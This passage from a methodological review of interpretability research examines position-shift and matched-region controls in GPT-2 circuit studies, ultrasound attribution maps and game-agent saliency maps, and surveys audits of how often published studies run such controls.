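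Each sentence has a twin that differs only in the number of the subject, such as "The guards near the doctors". The gap G is the log probability of the original sentence's verb minus that of the twin's verb. The researchers ran the original sentence with the circuit's activations copied from the twin and calculated

sufficiency = (G original − G after copying) / (G original − G twin).

If copying the circuit's activations has the same effect as changing the subject itself, sufficiency is 100%. They used 192 pairs for each change to the sentence:

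| Change | G original | G after copying | G twin | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | −2.30 | −3.48 | 83% |
| Adjective before the subject | 3.26 | −2.18 | −3.29 | 83% |
| Adjective before the second noun | 3.08 | −2.34 | −3.19 | 86% |
| Adverb before the verb | 3.70 | 0.56 | −3.87 | 42% |
| Opening such as "Apparently," | 3.00 | −1.88 | −3.00 | 81% |
| Opening such as "At the office," | 4.33 | −3.02 | −4.31 | 85% |
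| Two adjectives before the second noun | 3.11 | −2.43 | −3.17 | 88% |

The two openings are prefixes that move the subject and everything after it. Sufficiency hardly changed, so the circuit doesn't need the subject to be the second word of the sentence. The adverb is the exception, and distance can't easily explain it, because two adjectives put more distance between subject and verb and had no such effect. Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons may work only when the verb follows a noun. Here the circuit seems to depend on content, namely the kind of word just before the verb.

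The prefix result is weak evidence that the ten subject neurons still work at their new position, because the copying also covers the attention head and the eight neurons at the last token. This gives the head's output the twin's value regardless of what the subject neurons pass to it. On unchanged sentences, copying the head alone gave a sufficiency of 68%, so the subject neurons could have stopped working without lowering the 81% and 85% by much. Copying only those ten neurons at the subject's new position would test them directly.

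The table also has no ablation results, so it doesn't show whether the model still needs the circuit when a prefix is added. On unchanged sentences, mean ablation of the circuit removed 78% of the gap. Yao and colleagues repeated the ablation on sentences with relative clauses, sentences with no second noun and 80 sentences from Wikipedia, recomputing the averages for each set. It removed between 67% and 86% of the gap, but the subject was still the second word in all of these sentences.

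They don't report an old-place effect either. Their patching method would have given zero for it automatically, because both twins start with the same prefix. Measuring it would require either mean ablation with varied prefixes or copying the twin's subject activations into the old place.

The prefixes are also only a few tokens long, so they don't show what happens far into a document. A prefix shifts every word in the sentence by the same amount, so the words keep their order and spacing, and a circuit that finds the subject by counting back from the verb would still pass the test.

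### Swapping position signals in place

One way to test whether a circuit relies on position is to change the position signal without moving the words. GPT-2's learned position vectors make this easy. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) applied this test to a circuit of eight attention heads that completes three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer (".

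The most important head copies the initial of the word whose turn it is. For the second and third letters, it can identify that word from the letters already written, but for the first letter it needs another cue. The researchers swapped the position vectors of the first and third initials. If the head had relied on these vectors, it should have attended to the wrong word, but its attention barely changed.

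The circuit does use position, however. Tokens further into the text tend to give BOS less attention, so this amount can indicate a token's place, much like one of the leaks that Ruscio and colleagues traced in rotary models. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the amounts of attention that the first and third initials gave to BOS, in every head where the swap had lowered the correct letter's lead by at least 1%. This had a much larger effect, mainly on the first letter. Making both swaps together changed the average first prediction from the first word's initial to the third's. Swaps between neighbouring words did almost nothing, perhaps because their attention to BOS is too similar.

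A prefix would probably not disrupt this circuit, because the first word would still come before the third and presumably still give BOS more attention. A circuit can therefore keep working after a prefix is added even if it depends on word order.

### When the ablation helps the circuit

The way a researcher isolates a circuit can also make it do well on a longer prompt. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the known GPT-2 circuit for the Mary and John prompts. Earlier work had described the circuit as finding the repeated name, John, and suppressing it, which leaves Mary. They added sentences such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. These move the end of the prompt to later positions, but they also repeat Mary's name, so this isn't a pure shift. If the earlier description were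 right, the circuit should fail when both names appear twice.

They ran 200 prompts of each kind and compared Mary's lead over John in the full model with her lead when only the circuit was active:

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain because everything outside it was mean-ablated. Its heads that detect repetition receive input from only one token, John's second mention. The ablation replaced the input they would have received from Mary's second mention with an average. John was the only repeated name the circuit could detect, so it suppressed the right one. When Nainani and colleagues added ten connections for Mary's second mention, the ratio for those prompts fell from 1.285 to 0.77.

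The same thing could happen in a prefix test. If the ablation replaces everything the filler contributes with averages, the filler can't affect the circuit, and a good score shows little about how the filler affects the full model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) distinguishes between ablating at every token position and ablating only at positions outside a specified set, a choice that matters here. It's sensible to also run the full model on the shifted prompts and treat a ratio well above 1 as a warning.

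Nainani and colleagues also found that when each name appeared twice, both the model and the extended circuit did better if Mary came first. They traced this to a head that attends mostly to whichever name appears first. Swapping the two names can reveal such an order effect, but adding a prefix can't, because it doesn't change their order.

### Matching the control region in an image

For images, researchers often compare the effect of ablating a region with that of ablating a control region elsewhere. The control should have the same area, since removing more pixels usually changes the output more. It should also be equally far from the border, because a network may respond differently to the same change near the border.

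In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) studied two networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate what share of its blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They divided the image into a 7×7 grid and filled the cells covering the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound picture. As an area-matched control, they did the same to an equal number of cells outside the ventricle. In adults, ablating the ventricle changed a convolutional network's estimate 6.0 times as much as the control did. The ratio was 2.0 for a transformer and 3.4 for a convolutional network tested on children.

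The control cells don't match the ventricle's location. Han and Kim drew them at random from outside both the ventricle and the region that the attribution map highlighted. Of the 49 cells in the grid, 24 touch the border. If the ventricle covers eight cells away from the border, 24 of the remaining 41 are border cells, so about 59% of a random control would lie on the border. Leaving out the highlighted cells raises this share if they are mostly central. The control cells are also scattered, unlike the ventricle, which is one connected area.

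Part of each ratio could therefore come from where the control cells were. Since both networks had the same kind of control, location could explain the difference between 6.0 and 2.0 only if it affected the two networks differently. That's possible, because convolutional networks and transformers get position information in different ways.

A better control would match the cells ring by ring. The grid has 24 cells at the border, 16 in the next ring, 8 in the next and one at the centre. For each ventricle cell, the researcher draws a control cell from the same ring, or slides the whole outline of the ventricle to another place at the same distance from the border. If the ventricle fills a ring, no control cells remain at that distance. The researcher can instead crop the image to move the heart within the frame, then compare the ablation effect at the heart's old and new positions.

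The fill also needs to change the ventricle and the ordinary tissue by similar amounts. Han and Kim warn that their test would miss a model that relies only on where the dark region lies. The test may in fact catch such a model, because blood looks dark on ultrasound and filling the ventricle with pixels from the surrounding tissue should brighten it. But the same fill probably changes the brightness of ordinary tissue less, so filling the ventricle may have a larger effect partly because its pixels changed more. Reporting the average pixel change in both regions would show how large this difference is.

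In a video, the control also has to cover the same frames. When Han and Kim ablated only the two of 32 frames that had an expert outline, the transformer's estimate changed by 0.0173 for the ventricle and 0.0182 for the control. The transformer's ratio of 2.0 appeared only when they ablated all the frames, presumably because the 30 intact frames had been enough for the estimate.

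## How often published studies run these controls

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many studies run shift, crop or padding controls. The closest figure comes from Atrey and colleagues, who surveyed saliency maps of game-playing agents in the same paper as their Breakout experiment. They found that 11 of 90 papers used such maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those papers made 46 claims. In all 46, they treated the bright regions as showing what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only three of the 46 claims (7%) came with further experimental evidence.

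### What the three tests did

Annasamy and Sycara (2019) ran two of the three tests. Their maps suggested that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders, their agent tended to shoot from the far left, which helped it clear a triangle of enemy ships. When they inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships.

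The third test came from Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2018), who studied an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game. They generated frames that made the agent strongly favour a particular action. Many of these frames showed the submarine low on oxygen, even when the favoured action wasn't going up, the only sensible choice at that point. This suggested that the agent hadn't learned to surface for air. They then watched it play several more games, and it died mostly from suffocation.

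Going by the passages that Atrey and colleagues quote, none of the 46 claims had a full position-shift control. Only the inverted triangle test moved existing content, and the passage quoted for it describes the agent's behaviour, not a second saliency map. The pellet test added new content, and the extra games didn't move anything on purpose.

Some of the other claims had weaker evidence of this kind, because objects in games move on their own. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) compared consecutive frames and noticed that their agent ignored targets in the top part of the screen and that its attention didn't follow them. This helps to separate content from position, but other things in the game also change between frames, so Atrey and colleagues reasonably didn't count it as an experiment.

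### How uncertain the 7% is

If the 46 claims were independent draws from a larger literature, the 95% interval around 7% would run from about 2% to 18%. But 17 of them come from one paper by Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) and eight from Greydanus and colleagues, and authors who test one of their claims are more likely to test the others. Every paper in this sample tested either all of its claims or none. If Yang, Bai and colleagues had tested theirs, the share would have been 20 of 46, or 43%.

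Statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the average number of claims per paper, weighted towards papers with many claims, and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the claims within a paper are. In this survey m is 9.3. With ρ = 0.3, the 46 claims are equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 1% to 32%. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to five. Counting papers instead of claims gives 2 of 11, or 18%, with an interval of about 5% to 48%.

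These intervals also assume a random sample, but Atrey and colleagues searched for papers that cited one of four types of saliency map and left out several methods designed for one specific model. The 11 papers date from 2015 to 2019 and all study game-playing agents. The 7% therefore applies to early deep reinforcement learning, and it includes any further experiment, not only position-shift controls.

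### What broader audits measured

The most relevant recent audit is *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. On average, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects what the model does, with a range of 49% to 63% across six conferences.

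A position-shift control could count as a faithfulness test, but so could many other experiments, such as deleting the top-ranked pixels. The 56% isn't an upper limit on the use of shift controls either, since researchers could shift the content of their inputs without calling it a faithfulness test. The figure is also uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues agreed with 88% of the 25 model answers they checked by hand, but that is barely one answer for each of the 20 questions, so the check can't show how well the model answered the one about faithfulness.

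An older review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), gives more detail on the types of test. It covers 361 papers published at 12 conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a new explanation method, 33% supported it only with anecdotal evidence, such as a few chosen examples. The review sorts the quantitative tests into 29 types. For example, it lists 31 papers that removed or added features in order of importance. None of the 29 types is defined by moving the content.

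The nearest type is the stability test, which checks that a small change to the input that barely affects the output doesn't change the explanation much. Nauta and colleagues list 19 papers for it. This test is nearly the opposite of a position-shift control, because if the small change is a shift and nobody shifts the map back before comparing, a map that stays in place gets a perfect score. The list doesn't show that the true number of position-shift controls is zero, since some may be hidden in other categories, such as tests on artificial data, or in the appendices, which the reviewers didn't read.

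Inferring a rate from these audits would be risky, because their estimates differ by a factor of 30 even for user studies, which are easy to recognise. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of the papers that introduced a method, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found them in 11%. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found them in 0.7%, or 128 of 18,254 papers. The three audits covered different literatures, and the last used a keyword search to find papers that might include people.

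Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, audited a narrower practice, the use of Grad-CAM on vision transformers. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, so applying it to a transformer requires extra choices, such as which layer to use. They screened about 550 papers and read the 175 that used Grad-CAM or a related method on vision transformers. Only 26 (15%) justified their adaptation or cited an earlier one that they followed, and 135 (77%) used the maps only as visualisations.

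Wall and colleagues coded how authors reported Grad-CAM, but not whether they shifted any inputs. They estimate that a single standard vision transformer allows well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM. If a study doesn't specify which version it used, nobody else can run the control on its maps, because they can't compute the same map for a shifted image.

All of these audits try to cover a defined body of papers, so their percentages estimate how common a practice is within it. In a purposive sample, researchers pick papers that suit their argument, so the percentages apply only to those papers.

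Lin and Liu (2026) examined a purposive sample of ten papers in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a measured effect to support a causal conclusion, for example that patching one pathway doesn't activate a dormant one. A single coder found that none of the ten papers had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None ran a test that could have proved its claim false, and three ran a partial sensitivity analysis.

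Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no such sections. But they worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely show whether the paper has a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu say their figures are not estimates of prevalence. Their audit also isn't about position, and none of the three assumptions they list for activation patching mentions it.

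*Beyond Correctness* (Sheem, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ablations support the claims based on them. Its 25 comparisons come from nine studies of prediction from tables, not from interpretability research. The studies gave a model information about a table's contents, such as its column names, and then altered or removed that information. In 18 comparisons, the original authors claimed that the information improved predictions. Only one of these had a control that isolated the improvement, 11 did not, and the published descriptions of the other six were too vague to tell.

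The usual mistake is to treat harm from a misleading replacement as a benefit of the original. On one credit dataset, a model scored 0.066 higher with the correct column names than with shuffled ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it scored 0.003 lower with the correct names than with neutral labels, so the 0.066 gap came from the shuffled names misleading it, not from the correct names helping. An unusual fill value in an image ablation can mislead a network in the same way. Sheem and colleagues also say that their sample doesn't estimate how common the problem is, so 1 in 18 can't be used as a rate for research on tables, let alone for attribution maps.

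### How a proper count would work

To count properly, researchers would start from a defined set of papers, such as every paper at five conferences in one year that shows an attribution map or an ablation at a particular location. Searching the full text would find more of these papers than searching titles, because many papers that include heatmaps are about something else. The researchers would then draw papers at random, separately for images, games, time series and language, because the control differs between fields.

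The unit should be the claim. The control applies when authors say or imply that a location matters because of its content, as in "the model looks at the dog", and when someone could move that content without destroying its meaning. Each claim would then get one of five codes:

| Code | What the authors did |
|---|---|
| Run | Moved the same content and reported both the output and the map or ablation effect before and after the move |
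| Partly run | Moved the content but reported only the output, only the map, or only a few chosen examples |
| Not run | Left the content in place, or changed what it was instead of where it was |
| Not applicable | Made no claim about content, or studied content that can't meaningfully move |
| Unclear | Described the experiment too briefly to tell |

Under this rule, the inverted triangle in Space Invaders is "partly run", while the added pellet and the extra Seaquest games are "not run". The Breakout experiment is also "partly run", because Atrey and colleagues didn't report how the agent's outputs changed. Using a method with built-in equivariance, like Wróbel and colleagues' method, shouldn't count as running the control.

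Two people should code every claim independently, using precise rules. Sheem and colleagues first had their coders make one broad judgement about whether a control preserved everything else in the input. The coders agreed on 15 of 25 comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.265 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The team replaced this judgement with narrower yes-or-no checks and had the coders record the passage behind each answer. With the new checks, the coders independently reached the same verdict on 15 of the 18 claims about improved prediction, with a kappa of 0.693. For a position-shift control, suitable checks would include whether the content moved relative to the border, whether it otherwise stayed the same, and whether the authors recomputed the map.

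Kappa is especially important when a practice is rare. If two coders each marked 5% of the claims as "run" at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of them, almost always because both marked "not run".

Coders should also read the appendices, where authors often put extra checks, and look through any published code. A script that shifts images doesn't prove the authors looked at the result, so the count should list unreported controls separately. Writing to the authors could settle some unclear cases.

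Drawing one claim at random from each paper would avoid the clustering that affects the 7% figure. If the true share were about 7%, measuring it to within three percentage points would take about 280 papers. Two coders spending half an hour each on every paper would need about 280 hours in total. The result would describe the typical paper, and would describe the typical claim only if papers that make more claims were given more weight.

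A language model could do much of the reading, but its errors matter more when a practice is rare. Suppose that 5% of claims have the control and the model codes 88% of claims correctly, whether or not they have it. It would then report the control for

0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12 = 15.8%

of claims, three times the true share. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes, but people should still check every claim that it marks as "run", along with a random sample of the rest.

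### Why authors leave the control out

Some papers don't need these controls. Many show a heatmap only as an illustration and draw no conclusions from it, which may describe a good part of the 77% in the audit by Wall and colleagues. If a network is exactly shift-invariant by construction, a plain gradient map must follow the content, so a proof can replace the experiment. Studies of tabular data don't need a shift control because each column has a fixed meaning, and moving a value to another column would change what the value means. Studies that already place the informative part at random positions and report the results for each position have in effect run the control.

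Other studies use saliency maps only to generate hypotheses, as Atrey and colleagues recommend. A hypothesis about what an agent is doing doesn't need a control until someone presents it as a finding.

In some fields the control is hard to run. Atrey and colleagues had Toybox, which let them edit Breakout, but most games have no editable version. They note that researchers could edit the pixels instead, though this is more tedious. They also warn that their method wouldn't suit repeated interventions on agents with memory, because these agents can carry information from one intervention to the next.

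Authors may also not know about the control, since guidance on attribution maps doesn't always include it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists ten things to report, including sanity checks, known failure modes and a measure of faithfulness or stability, but moving the content isn't one of them.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods on trained models. About 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. More than half had chosen their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. The sample is small and may not be typical.

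Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blame the visual appeal of heatmaps, which can make people feel that they understand a model whether or not the map is accurate. They also argue that researchers too rarely state hypotheses that could turn out to be false. For example, "the dog's head is important" is hard to disprove with a single heatmap, whereas "the bright region will follow the head when we shift the crop" is easy to test because it specifies the control to run.

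Some researchers may also run these controls without reporting them. They might drop a claim if the attribution map failed to move, or think the result not worth a paragraph if it moved as expected. Either way, the share of published studies that report the test would be lower than the share of researchers who ran it.

For a pretrained image classifier, the basic control takes only a second crop and a second attribution map, so effort is an unlikely reason for studies of these classifiers to omit it. Unfamiliarity seems more plausible, and a survey of researchers could test this.
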